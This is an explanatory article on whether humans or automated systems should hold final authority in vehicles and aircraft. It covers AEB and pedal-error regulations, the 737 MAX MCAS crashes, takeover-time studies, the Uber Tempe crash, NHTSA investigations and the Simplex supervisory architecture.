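Automatic emergency braking (AEB) usually intervenes while a person is driving, and the driver may cancel it. The Australian Department of Infrastructure's *Australian Design Rule 98/02* reproduces UN Regulation 152, which sets the rules for cars. When the system detects an imminent collision, it must demand a deceleration of at least 5 m/s². If it can foresee a collision with a car ahead early enough, it must warn the driver at least 0.8 seconds before braking. In good conditions, a normally loaded car travelling at up to 42 km/h must avoid hitting a stationary car. From 60 km/h, it must slow to 35 km/h or less before impact.

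These figures hold only if the driver does not interrupt AEB. Any "positive action" that indicates awareness of the emergency may interrupt it, such as operating the indicator or pressing the accelerator to the floor, and the manufacturer must list the actions that count. If a car has a switch that turns AEB off altogether, using it must take at least two deliberate actions and must be impossible above 10 km/h. AEB must come back on the next time the driver starts the car.

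Seiniger (2021), in slides on the development of these rules, says the driver has priority because the system's crash calculation may be wrong and the system cannot reliably know what the driver intends. Seiniger considers intervention safe once the driver can no longer avoid the obstacle by steering.

On fast roads, a driver can still steer around an obstacle after it is too late to stop. Moving a car 1.8 metres sideways with an acceleration of 6 m/s² takes √(2 × 1.8/6) ≈ 0.8 seconds at any speed. To stop short of a stationary obstacle by braking at 9 m/s², a car travelling at v metres per second must start braking v/(2 × 9) seconds before it would otherwise hit the obstacle. This is 0.9 seconds at 60 km/h and 1.9 seconds at 120 km/h. The last moments for braking and steering are therefore nearly the same in town but about a second apart on a motorway, where a system that brakes early enough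 to stop may interfere with a swerve that would have worked.

The rule's weakness is that a hard press on the accelerator is poor evidence of awareness. *Rapport d’enquête technique sur l’accident d’un véhicule électrique* (2024), by France's land transport accident investigation bureau, BEA-TT, examines a fatal crash in Paris on 11 December 2021. A Tesla under manual control braked suddenly. BEA-TT's English summary, *Paris 13th*, concludes that AEB had probably triggered in error, as the driver identified no obstacle nearby. The driver probably mistook this for regenerative braking, which slows an electric car when the driver eases off the accelerator, and pressed the accelerator hard without realising it. The press cancelled AEB and the car accelerated sharply.

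BEA-TT recommended that pressing the accelerator should no longer cancel emergency braking, as quoted in Tesla's published reply. In September 2025 France raised the matter with the UN working party on automated vehicles and said that its market surveillance authority had received hundreds of reports. The minutes appear in GlobalAutoRegs' *Improving AEBS Reliability* (2025). The car makers' association OICA replied that pressing the accelerator is one way to suppress unwanted braking. It also questioned whether the AEB rules were the main cause of a crash in which the car had reached 140 km/h in a city.

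The braking in Paris was probably a false alarm, so the driver had good reason to want it to end. If the car had ignored the accelerator, it would have stopped in the middle of an avenue for no reason, which would have been far less harmful than what happened. On a motorway, though, a needless stop could cause a serious crash. The Connexion's *Drivers in France bring legal case over 'phantom braking'* reports a complaint by eleven motorists, one of whom says the phantom braking happened at 100 km/h with children in the car.

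Drivers may also cancel braking that they need. GlobalAutoRegs' *Analysis of AEB Fitted Passenger Cars in Fatal Road Crashes in Finland* (2026) summarises a study of 75 fatal crashes between 2018 and 2023. The driver's input prevented AEB from activating in 8 of them, and AEB started to brake in only 2. The sample excludes fatal crashes that AEB prevented, so it can't show how useful AEB is, but in some of the 8 crashes someone may have died because the driver's input took priority. A UN group began revising the AEB rules in April 2026 and has false braking on its agenda. It plans to submit a formal draft in September 2028, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automatic Emergency Braking (AEBS2) reports to GRVA* (2026).

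### Pedal-error control, which limits the driver

A pedal-error system prevents or weakens acceleration when the driver seems to have pressed the wrong pedal. Japan proposed international rules for it, and UN News' *Road safety gets a boost with new UN fix for 'pedal error'* reports that older drivers there are eight times more likely than others to make this mistake. The minutes in GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal to start discussions on Acceleration Control for Pedal Error (ACPE)* (2022) record that when Japan presented the idea, Germany's expert remarked that such systems potentially override the driver, and OICA's expert added that regulators had so far not accepted this for simpler systems such as AEB. Regulators soon changed their position, and the new rules entered into force on 23 June 2025, according to UN Treaty Collection's *United Nations Regulation No. 175* (2024).

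The Japanese transport ministry's *ペダル踏み間違い時加速抑制装置に関する国際基準の概要* describes the original test. The car stands 1.0 or 1.5 metres from an obstacle, and the tester presses the accelerator all the way down. The car passes if it doesn't hit the obstacle, or if it hits at no more than 8 km/h and at least 30% more slowly than it would have been going without the obstacle. A car that accelerates at 3 m/s² reaches √(2 × 3 × 1.5) = 3 m/s, or 10.8 km/h, after 1.5 metres, so the 30% rule limits its impact speed to 7.6 km/h. A powerful electric car that accelerates at 6 m/s² would reach 15.3 km/h, so the 8 km/h limit is stricter for that car.

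An amended version adds pedestrians to the obstacles and introduces a test in which the car is already creeping forward, as an automatic does when the driver releases the brake. In that test, the car must avoid the collision or start limiting its acceleration by the moment of impact. The car must also give the driver a visual warning and show when the system is off. Japan will apply this version to new models from September 2030, according to MLIT's *ペダル踏み間違い時加速抑制装置に関する国際基準（R175-01）の概要* (2026).

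The best field figures come from a manufacturer. Fleet Auto News' *Toyota research shows how to reduce accidents while reversing* (2016) reprints a Toyota survey of about 2,500 accidents, drawn from insurers that covered about 60,000 cars of three models. Pedal-error accidents fell by about 70% with Toyota's system, which applies the brakes as well as cutting the accelerator. Smith's *Pedal Misapplication* found, in a simulation based on real crashes, that suppressing acceleration alone did little, and that the benefit depended heavily on the thresholds and could be substantially larger with braking added. Much of the reduction Toyota reported is therefore probably due to the braking.

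A narrow trigger also leaves many errors uncorrected. Canada reviewed 14 real pedal-error collisions and found that only a few would trigger a system built to Regulation 175, according to minutes published by GlobalAutoRegs. Toyota (2020) went further with a function that works even when there is no obstacle. Its engineers compared crashes in which the driver had fully pressed the accelerator with data from connected cars, then excluded situations in which drivers need to accelerate hard, such as turning right (across oncoming traffic in Japan) or pulling away after a stop. The function starts only when someone unlocks the car with a special key. With the ordinary key, the accelerator works as usual, so a worried owner can agree to the restriction in advance without imposing it on other drivers.

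A full press of the accelerator can now have opposite effects under two UN regulations. In a moving car it may cancel emergency braking, but in a car standing in front of a wall the system must resist it. The driver may be making the same mistake in both cases. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for improvements to the AEBS Regulations* (2025) reports that Germany proposed in September 2025 that the working party examine AEB in the context of pedal errors.

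### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people after false sensor readings caused software to repeatedly counteract the pilots' inputs. The software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), used fixed rules rather than a trained model, but it raises the same question of whether the human or the system should have authority.

The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted further forward, and they tended to push the nose up when the aircraft was already flying at a steep angle to the air. Boeing added MCAS to counteract this during manual flight with the flaps up. It moved the horizontal stabiliser, the large tail surface that sets the aircraft's trim. Pilots raise and lower the nose with the control column, which moves the elevator, a smaller surface hinged to the stabiliser. If the stabiliser tilts far enough, the elevator cannot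 make up for it.

MCAS took the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, from only one of the aircraft's two sensors. When the reading was too high, MCAS turned the stabiliser nose-down at 0.27 degrees per second. At low speed it could turn the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees, which took about nine seconds. The pilots could interrupt this with the electric trim switches on the column. But if the reading was still too high five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS started again, and a faulty sensor could keep the reading too high for the whole flight.

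On earlier 737s, pulling back on the column also stopped the stabiliser from trimming nose-down. Boeing bypassed this cut-off while MCAS was active, because MCAS was meant to work when a pilot was pulling the nose up too far. Pulling back still moved the elevator. The pilots' manuals did not explain MCAS, so crews had no reason to expect the change.

On 29 October 2018, the left sensor of a Lion Air aircraft read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down more than twenty times, and the captain repeatedly trimmed it back up. He then handed control to the first officer, who trimmed it up less. The aircraft dived into the Java Sea with 189 people on board. The evening before, a different crew had faced the same fault in the same aircraft. They cut the power to the stabiliser motor with two switches on the centre console and landed safely.

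On 10 March 2019, the crew of an Ethiopian Airlines flight also used those switches after the aircraft's left sensor failed shortly after take-off. With the power off, they had to move the stabiliser with a hand wheel, but the aircraft was flying so fast that air loads made the wheel too hard to turn. They appear to have switched the power back on. MCAS then pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died.

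The US Federal Aviation Administration approved a redesign of MCAS in November 2020. The system now compares both angle-of-attack sensors and stays off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It acts only once each time the angle becomes too high, and it can't move the stabiliser further than the pilots can counteract with the column alone. Pilots must now train for MCAS failures in a simulator.

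### Who should have final authority?

Some people argue that the human should always be able to override the system, because the system may misperceive and nobody can correct a system that refuses correction. The 737 MAX strongly supports this argument. So does the Mountain View driver's small turn of the wheel in February 2018, which worked because nothing resisted it for long.

The opposing argument is that in some moments the system is measurably better than the driver, as with pedal-error control and anti-lock braking. Anti-lock brakes, which Regulation 152 requires on any car with AEB, release the pressure on a wheel that is about to lock, however hard the driver presses the pedal. They rely on wheel-speed sensors and act for fractions of a second at a time. Drivers have accepted this for decades. But a figure such as Toyota's 70% measures only the reduction in accidents, and doesn't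 count drivers whom the system held back when they needed to move, for example when a barrier had come down in front of them on a level crossing.

What happened in Paris does not clearly support either argument, because the system probably made the first mistake and the driver the second. A rule that always favoured either the system or the driver would have given the wrong result at one of those moments.

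It is more useful to compare the harms. Let p be the probability that the driver's input is a mistake, given that the system's conditions for refusing it have been met. Let A be the harm if the car obeys a mistaken input, and R the harm if it refuses a correct one. Refusing causes less expected harm when pA > (1 − p)R, which means when

p > R/(A + R)

In a car park, a wrongful refusal usually delays the driver by a few seconds, while a mistaken full press of the accelerator can kill a pedestrian. If obeying a mistaken override would do 50 times as much harm as refusing a correct one, the system should refuse once the probability that the driver is wrong exceeds about 2%. For a swerve on a motorway, the two harms may be equal, and the system should refuse only if the driver is more likely to be wrong than right. In the two MAX crashes, the pilots were right to pull the nose up and a refusal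 could destroy the aircraft, so refusing could not have been justified.

The trigger should therefore be narrow, so that p is high whenever the system refuses. A full press of the accelerator with a wall a metre away is a narrow trigger, because few drivers would intend it. The original MCAS had a much broader trigger, since it reacted to any high reading from one sensor. Requiring independent evidence of the hazard raises p further, because a single fault can then no longer cause a false alarm. The lack of this requirement is the main gap in Regulation 157. A manufacturer could close it voluntarily by suppressing a swerve only when radar and camera both detect a vehicle in the next lane.

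A time limit keeps R small. MCAS limited each movement to 2.5 degrees, but it could repeat the movement every few seconds, so the limit did little to restrict the total movement. The redesign fixed this by allowing only one activation per event.

When a system refuses an override, the person also needs another way to take control, in case the trigger and the evidence are both wrong. It must be one that a frightened person will find and be able to use. The cut-off switches on the 737 MAX saved one crew, but the next crew did not use them, and the Ethiopian Airlines pilots used them but then could not turn the manual trim wheel. During emergency braking, a car could ignore a continuous press on the accelerator but stop braking if the driver releases the pedal and presses it again. A driver who notices false braking could then cancel it, while one who is holding down the wrong pedal would stay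 protected. The risk is that panicking drivers would pump the pedal and cancel braking they need, and a simulator study could test how many do.

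## Can a driver notice the need to override and act in time?

Even if a car accepts every input, a driver needs time to override it. The driver must notice that something is wrong, understand what it is, decide to intervene, use the wheel or a pedal, and then stabilise the vehicle. Any of these steps can fail. The distracted driver in the Mountain View crash probably never noticed that anything was wrong. Other drivers see an obstacle clearly but do nothing because they expect the car to deal with it.

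To override the system, a driver has to notice the problem, decide whether to intervene, understand the traffic, act and stabilise the car, all unaided. A transition demand, in which the system asks the driver to take over, removes the first two steps. Most research on reaction times covers these requested takeovers, so the times it reports are probably too short for overrides that drivers must start themselves.

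### The sequence after a transition demand

United Nations Regulation 157 requires Level 3 lane keeping systems to check whether the driver is available to respond. The system may treat the driver as available only if, within the last 30 seconds, it has detected at least two separate signs of availability, such as blinking, a deliberate head movement, or the use of a control that only the driver operates. Otherwise it must warn the driver immediately, and if the warning lasts 15 seconds, it must issue a transition demand. It must also issue one if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the seat belt.

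Other demands come from the road or the car. For an event that the system knows about in advance, such as the motorway exit on the driver's route, the demand must come early enough for the car to stop before the event even if the driver never responds. For roadworks, missing lane markings or a failure, it must come as soon as the system detects the problem. The system then keeps driving while the warnings grow stronger. At a constant 130 km/h, the highest speed the regulation allows, the sequence looks like this if nobody responds:

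| Time after the demand starts | What happens | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Visual signal with a sound or vibration; films and other entertainment on the car's displays stop | 0 m |
| 4 s at the latest | Stronger warning, which must include one the driver can feel | 144 m |
| 10 s at the earliest | Minimum risk manoeuvre begins | 361 m |
| 19 s | Standstill | 524 m |

The last row assumes braking at 4 m/s², the most the system should aim for during the manoeuvre. From 130 km/h, or 36.1 m/s, stopping then takes 36.1/4 = 9 seconds and 36.1²/(2 × 4) = 163 metres. The system may brake harder only briefly to get the driver's attention, or after a severe failure. It may also slow the car as soon as the demand starts, and slowing at 1.5 m/s² would shorten the first 361 metres by 75 metres. Above 60 km/h, the regulation permits only systems that can change lanes during the manoeuvre,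 so the car may be able to reach the hard shoulder instead of stopping in its lane.

The ten seconds are a minimum, but the manoeuvre may start at once after a severe failure of the system or the vehicle. If an obstacle appears during the ten seconds, the system has to brake for it, with full force if necessary. In many simulator studies, the car hits the obstacle unless the driver avoids it. A driver who reacts slowly should therefore be safer in an approved car than in such a study, provided that the system detects the obstacle.

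The availability check is much slower than the takeover. A driver who falls asleep just after the system has confirmed availability from two signs may get no warning for 30 seconds. Another 15 seconds of warnings and 10 seconds of transition demand bring the total to 55 seconds, and a car at 130 km/h covers almost 2 km in that time before it begins to stop. This is the longest delay the rule permits, and a camera that recognises closed eyes could shorten it considerably. The delay is tolerable only because a Level 3 system can drive the car throughout, whereas in a Level 2 car nobody would be watching for the system's mistakes.

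### How long drivers take

Researchers usually measure takeover time from the request to the driver's first deliberate input. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, gives the usual criterion for that input as turning the steering wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal by more than 10%. Takeover time therefore includes the first four steps but not the last.

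*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), a meta-analysis of 129 studies, was the main reference for years. The mean takeover times it collected ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds. It found that drivers took over sooner when the situation was urgent and when the alert was audible or vibrated. They took longer when holding a device or doing a visual task. Age had no consistent effect. Drivers were also faster if they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment. The results may therefore understate how long real drivers take, because a real driver's first urgent request may come after months without one.

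The average takeover time of 2.72 seconds is well below the ten-second limit, but *Transition from automated to manual driving* (Martens and Zhang, 2020) warns that the analysis used group means, that individual drivers could have taken much longer, and that it did not cover the quality of the takeover. Takeover times are typically skewed, with some drivers taking much longer than most. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues list, older drivers who were reading took 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds. If their times followed a lognormal distribution, a common skewed curve, about 8% of such drivers would need more than 7 seconds and about 1% more than 10.

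Takeover times in real cars can be much shorter. Liang and colleagues calculated an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers reported. Those drivers were probably watching the road, unlike the simulator participants who were reading or watching films. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025) also used real cars and describes its results as relatively short reference values because its drivers were young, experienced and highly attentive.

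Experiments commonly give drivers seven seconds to take over, but some of the researchers who tested this interval found that drivers still had a poor grasp of the situation. Liang and colleagues compared the time that ten studies recommended with the time drivers needed for their first input. Drivers made their first input after 2.65 seconds on average, and the recommendations left a further 6 seconds. The total of 8.65 seconds is a little below the ten seconds in Regulation 157, so ten seconds looks adequate for a typical driver but tight for a slow one.

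More warning time isn't always better, because drivers use some of it up. In one study, the average takeover time rose from 2.07 seconds with a 3-second budget to 3.47 seconds with an 11-second budget. If the request comes long before anything is visible, the driver may also take it for a false alarm and ignore it. Liang and colleagues therefore propose that the car predict how long the individual driver will need in the current traffic and add a buffer. This is sensible for a motorway exit, which the system can predict minutes ahead. It helps less when the system detects a fallen load 150 metres away, because at 130 km/h the car reaches it in about four seconds, even if the driver needs longer.

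### Control after the takeover

Recent work has shifted its focus from how fast drivers respond to how well they respond. In the simulator study *Highly automated driving* (Schnebelen, Mars and colleagues, 2025), drivers read a text on a side screen for about six minutes while the car followed another vehicle at 110 km/h. Two seconds after the text stopped, the vehicle in front moved left to reveal a stationary car eight seconds ahead. An alert told the driver to take over. Two other cars were approaching in the left lane at 120 km/h, and the first entered the blind spot three seconds after the alert. A driver who wanted to swerve left thus had about five seconds to find that car in the mirror and judge its speed.

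In an earlier study with a similar scenario, 59% of drivers hit another vehicle. Many of them may have been quick enough by the usual measure of takeover time. But drivers need to know what is in the next lane to swerve safely, and these drivers had spent the previous minutes reading.

Schnebelen and colleagues used a series of mental tests to predict which of 113 drivers would crash. Their best model was right about 71% of the time. Drivers did better if they had a good spatial memory, could track a moving target by hand and drove a lot. Those who were better at suppressing distractions crashed more often, possibly because they had concentrated harder on the text. If the crash rate was again about 59%, predicting a crash for every driver would be right equally often, so the tests improve prediction but not enough to identify which drivers can be relied on.

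*Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Liang, Kästle and colleagues, 2025) analysed 466 takeovers by 57 drivers, who had seven seconds at 100 km/h to change lanes around a crash. Drivers who were more aware of the traffic responded sooner, but the quality of the manoeuvre depended more on what the researchers call spare capacity, the difference between what a driver can handle and what the situation demands. A quick response could even indicate a poor takeover, since a driver who brakes hard before looking around may leave too little room for the car behind.

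Takeovers can also be rough because automatic steering interrupts the way drivers' eyes continuously guide their hands. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (2026) cites an experiment in which drivers who took over from automatic steering to avoid an obstacle strayed further sideways and left a smaller time margin than drivers who had been steering all along. So a driver who takes hold of the wheel after three seconds may need several more to steer normally again.

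### When no warning comes

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports the best-known experiment on unprompted overrides, from Volvo Cars. In it, 76 drivers supervised a car on a test track for 30 minutes. The car steered and kept its distance from a vehicle ahead almost perfectly, at up to 70 km/h. A person hidden in the back seat could take control if necessary. The researchers had told the drivers that the system might not react to objects in the lane and that they must then intervene. Drivers received reminders if they looked away too much, and some also had to keep their hands on the wheel.

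After half an hour the vehicle ahead swerved around an obstacle, either an inflatable car or a filled garbage bag. The test car neither braked nor gave a warning. Of the 76 drivers, 21 (28%) hit the obstacle while looking at it. With a sample of this size, the true rate for similar drivers could plausibly be between 19% and 39%.

In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) reviewed videos of the same drives to find out which step had failed. The obstacle first came into view about 11 seconds ahead, as the car came over a crest, but the vehicle in front then hid it until the test car was about three seconds away. After the drive, participants rated how far they had trusted the car to handle the situation. All 21 who crashed were among the 46 with high trust, and none of the 26 with low trust crashed.

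Low-trust and high-trust drivers noticed the obstacle at about the same time, first showing visible surprise a little over seven seconds before they reached it. But the low-trust drivers began to steer a median of 1.91 seconds before the obstacle (37 metres at 70 km/h), and the high-trust drivers only 1.10 seconds before it (21 metres). About half of the drivers who crashed never steered, a third never put a hand on the wheel, and none braked. Nearly all of them said afterwards that they had expected the car to act, so for most of them the failure was in deciding to act.

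Pipkorn and colleagues explain this through drivers' predictions. As a car approaches an obstacle, the obstacle grows in the driver's field of view. A person who is driving reacts when it grows more than expected, but a person who expects the automation to brake accepts more growth before reacting, because the obstacle should keep growing until the braking starts. An earlier experiment with adaptive cruise control supports this account. When the system silently failed to respond to a braking car, drivers using it braked later than those using ordinary cruise control, which never brakes for traffic.

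Waiting to see whether the car will act uses up time that the driver needs. Suppose a system normally brakes for a red light at 3 m/s² and the driver can brake at up to 8 m/s². At a speed of v metres per second, the time between the moment when the system should start braking and the last moment when the driver can still stop is

(v/2) × (1/3 − 1/8)

This leaves the driver 1.4 seconds at 50 km/h, or 2.3 seconds at 80 km/h, to notice that the car is not slowing down, decide that it won't, and move a foot to the brake. A driver who never trusted the system would brake at the usual point.

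Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel made no clear difference to whether they crashed. Of the 30 drivers who had to hold it, 9 crashed, compared with 12 of the 46 who did not have to. This may not apply to other failures. Pipkorn and colleagues cite a study in which the car drifted out of its lane without warning, and drivers intervened more successfully if the car required hands on the wheel after they had ignored reminders to watch the road. Holding the wheel plausibly helps most when the error is in the steering, because the driver can feel the wheel turn the wrong way.

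The 28% figure has several limitations. The drivers were all Volvo employees on a track without other traffic, and they may have minded hitting a garbage bag less than hitting a person or a real car. They rated their trust after the event, so those who had just crashed may have adjusted their answers to fit. The 2021 analysis uses the same drives, so it is not a replication. Still, inattention does not explain the result well, because nearly everyone was watching the road in the last two seconds. Ignorance of the system's limits does not explain it well either, because the researchers had described those limits beforehand, to most of the drivers in a classroom.

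### The Tempe crash

In Tempe, Arizona, an automated test car relied on its operator to act in an emergency but did not tell the operator that one had begun. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* describes the crash of 18 March 2018, in which a Volvo XC90 that Uber had converted killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night. Its operator was supposed to watch the road with hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake. The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data and an inward-facing camera:

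| Seconds before impact | Automated driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Drives at about 44 mph | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Classification alternates between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Changes the classification to "bicycle" | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Changes it to "other", partly in the car's path, and plans to steer around it | Looking down |
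| 1.2 | Changes it to "bicycle", fully in the car's path, and suppresses braking for one second | Looking down |
| 1 | Braking still suppressed | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking ahead |
| 0.02 | Disengages when the operator turns the wheel | Steers left |

The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later. The system had tracked her for more than five seconds without correctly predicting her path. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it kept treating her as a new object that was either stationary or travelling along the next lane. It was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

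Uber had added the one-second suppression because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. During that second, the system was meant to check the hazard while the operator took control, but the operator got no signal that the second had started. If the system then calculated that its permitted braking could no longer prevent the collision, it sounded an alert and began to slow down gently instead of braking hard to reduce the impact.

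Removing the suppression alone would have changed little, because Uber had also capped the rate at which braking could increase at 5 m/s² per second. In 1.2 seconds the car could have slowed by only ½ × 5 × 1.2² = 3.6 m/s, or about 8 mph, and would have hit the pedestrian at around 35 mph. When the radar first detected her, the car was more than 100 metres away and could have stopped in about 22 metres with full braking on that road. The system lost nearly all the available time in the first two steps, noticing and understanding.

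The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had enough time to avoid the Uber crash or reduce its severity. Phone records show that the operator was streaming a television show. While the car was moving on public roads that evening, the operator spent 34% of the time looking down towards the centre console, once for 26.5 seconds straight. The NTSB called this a typical effect of "automation complacency", the loss of vigilance that comes from watching a machine that nearly always works. Uber's cars had completed the same route about 50,000 times. The company had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, and it rarely reviewed the camera recordings that would have shown what the remaining operator was doing.

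The Volvo also had its own collision warning and emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's path, assuming ideal sensors. The factory system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started to brake 1.4 seconds before it. It would have avoided the collision in 17 cases and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Uber and Volvo turned it off because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and because the brake unit had no rule for choosing between two sets of braking commands. Engineers can design such a rule. After the crash, Uber kept the Volvo functions active, put a second operator back in the car and monitored operators' attention in real time.

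### US investigations of assistance systems

The operator in Tempe had three weeks of training, but owners of ordinary cars with driver assistance generally have none. The US regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has spent years investigating how well these drivers supervise the systems. When it closed its main investigation of Tesla's Autopilot in April 2024, it concluded that Autopilot had weak checks on driver engagement and loose limits on when it could operate. It also found that Autopilot resisted manual steering and then switched off, whereas comparable systems paused lane centring and resumed it automatically. NHTSA thought this could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving.

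That finding fits the IIHS survey, in which owners of systems that stay on while the driver steers were more ready to intervene. A driver reluctant to touch the wheel may wait to see whether the car corrects itself, as the drivers who crashed on Volvo's test track apparently did. In the same month, NHTSA opened an investigation of Ford's BlueCruise after the two fatal Mustang Mach-E crashes that the NTSB also examined. In January 2025, NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage that can precede a recall.

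Attention has since moved to Tesla's Full Self-Driving, which also steers through junctions and still requires supervision. NHTSA began a preliminary evaluation of about 2.88 million cars on 9 October 2025, according to Sina's *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026). Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026) says that NHTSA had 58 reports of traffic violations, including 14 crashes with 23 injured people. In six reports, the car entered a junction on a red light and collided with another vehicle. In such cases, a driver at 50 km/h may have less than a second and a half to realise that the car isn't going to stop. An October 2024 investigation of about 2.4 million cars concerns four crashes in poor visibility, where the driver may see the hazard no earlier than the cameras detect it.

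dpa-AFX's *NHTSA Opens Investigation Into Fatal Tesla Crash In Texas* (2026) reports that NHTSA started a special investigation in June 2026 of a fatal Model 3 crash in Katy, Texas. NHTSA's newest inquiries concern cars with no driver to supervise them. Its *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) announces an audit of how Tesla certified the Cybercab, which went into commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026 without a fixed steering wheel or pedals. In October the agency was evaluating a petition about Tesla's robotaxis, recorded in *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026). A passenger who notices such a car speeding past a school has no pedal to slow it down.

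### Can monitoring and better alerts narrow the gap?

Manufacturers and regulators often reply that a car can monitor its driver and warn one who stops paying attention. When the car asks the driver to take over, the design of the alert measurably affects how quickly the driver responds. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues list, drivers who were watching a video took over after 2.42 seconds on average when the alert was only visual, and after 1.88 seconds when it also vibrated. For drivers on the phone, the times were 2.56 and 2.15 seconds. At 130 km/h, a car travels about 18 metres in half a second. The gain is useful but smaller than the variation between drivers, whose takeover times had a standard deviation of about one second in most of the groups.

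Monitoring the driver can also help when the system hasn't detected its own mistake. A camera might have caught the driver in Mountain View looking at a phone, and live monitoring might have caught the operator in Tempe, who looked down 23 times in the three minutes before the crash.

But a driver who is looking at the road isn't necessarily ready to act. In Victor and colleagues' experiments, reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and, where required, their hands on the wheel, yet 28% still crashed. The reminders may have prevented some crashes, but the experiments can't show whether they did, because all 76 drivers received them when they looked away and there was no comparable group without them.

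The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety organisation, raised the same objection to new UN rules for Level 2 systems. According to ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), a UN working party agreed in January 2026 to let such systems start manoeuvres like overtaking without the driver's confirmation, and to let drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways during these manoeuvres. The main safeguard is a check that the driver is looking ahead. ETSC argues that eye tracking cannot detect a driver whose mind is elsewhere. The test-track results suggest that even a driver who is thinking about the obstacle can still expect the car to brake for it.

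Monitoring could improve by looking for habits as well as single glances. Pipkorn and colleagues describe a further analysis of the Volvo drives, which found three patterns in the half hour before the obstacle that were associated with a higher risk of crashing. Some drivers looked at the road too little, some stared at its centre, and some were slow to respond to reminders. The first pattern was the most common and appeared in 70% of those who crashed. A car could use these patterns to identify drivers who rely on it too much, then make them do more of the steering or switch the assistance off. However, the patterns come from only 21 crashes, so they would need to be tested on other drivers first.

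Another approach is to have the person drive and the computer take control only when an eye tracker detects distraction. This keeps the driver practised and avoids long stretches of passive watching. De Winter and colleagues, who argue that people are probably unsuited to supervising today's automation, compared this backup approach with supervision in a simulator with 91 participants. They suggest not announcing when the backup is active, so that drivers do not come to rely on it. But the AI component steers when the driver is looking away, so the driver is unlikely to notice if it picks the wrong lane line.

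## Can a supervisory system override the AI without waiting for a person?

A supervisory system can check each command from an AI component before the car carries it out, and it can replace a dangerous one sooner than a driver could react. The Volvo in Tempe had a simple version, its factory emergency braking, but Uber had switched it off. Such a system doesn't depend on an attentive person, but its sensors and rules can also be wrong.

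### The Simplex architecture

Many of these systems follow the Simplex architecture, which Seto, Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), its original purpose was to let engineers test new, complex controllers safely on safety-critical systems. It has three parts:

- The advanced controller normally runs the system. It performs well, but nobody has verified that it is safe. In a car, this is the AI component.
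- The baseline controller is simple enough for engineers to verify. In a car, it may do no more than brake to a standstill.
- The decision module chooses which controller's command reaches the actuators.

In each control cycle, the AI component proposes a command and the decision module predicts the resulting state. If the baseline controller could still keep the car safe starting from that state, the command goes through. If not, the baseline controller takes over. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) explains that the decision module can also switch back to the AI component once the car is safe and stable.

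The decision module doesn't have to determine whether a command is the right one. Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* illustrates the idea with a program that sorts a list. A fast sorting program may be too complex to verify, but it is easy to check whether its output is in order. If the output is wrong or late, a slow, verified program sorts the list instead. Driving commands are harder to check because nobody can specify the correct steering angle for every situation. Simplex therefore rejects a command only if the system might not be able to recover from it.

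Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, which has two flight controllers. The normal controller is complex and was new with the 777. The secondary one uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. While the normal controller is flying, the aircraft should stay within the conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

The guarantee holds only if faults in the advanced controller cannot corrupt the decision module or the baseline controller, and both run on time. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that both must run in every control cycle, so an operating system crash that stops either one removes the protection. In a car, a supervisor that shares a computer with the AI component therefore needs protected memory and guaranteed processing time.

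### The recoverable set

The decision module must determine how close to danger the car can get before the baseline controller can no longer keep it safe. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines two sets of states for this. A state is admissible if it satisfies all the safety constraints, such as not touching another vehicle. An admissible state is recoverable if the baseline controller can keep the system in recoverable states from then on.

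A car that can brake at 6 m/s² and is approaching a stationary obstacle at 20 m/s (72 km/h) needs 20²/(2 × 6) = 33.3 metres to stop. At 33.3 metres from the obstacle, its state is on the edge of the recoverable set. At 25 metres, its state is still admissible, because the car hasn't hit anything, but is no longer recoverable by braking.

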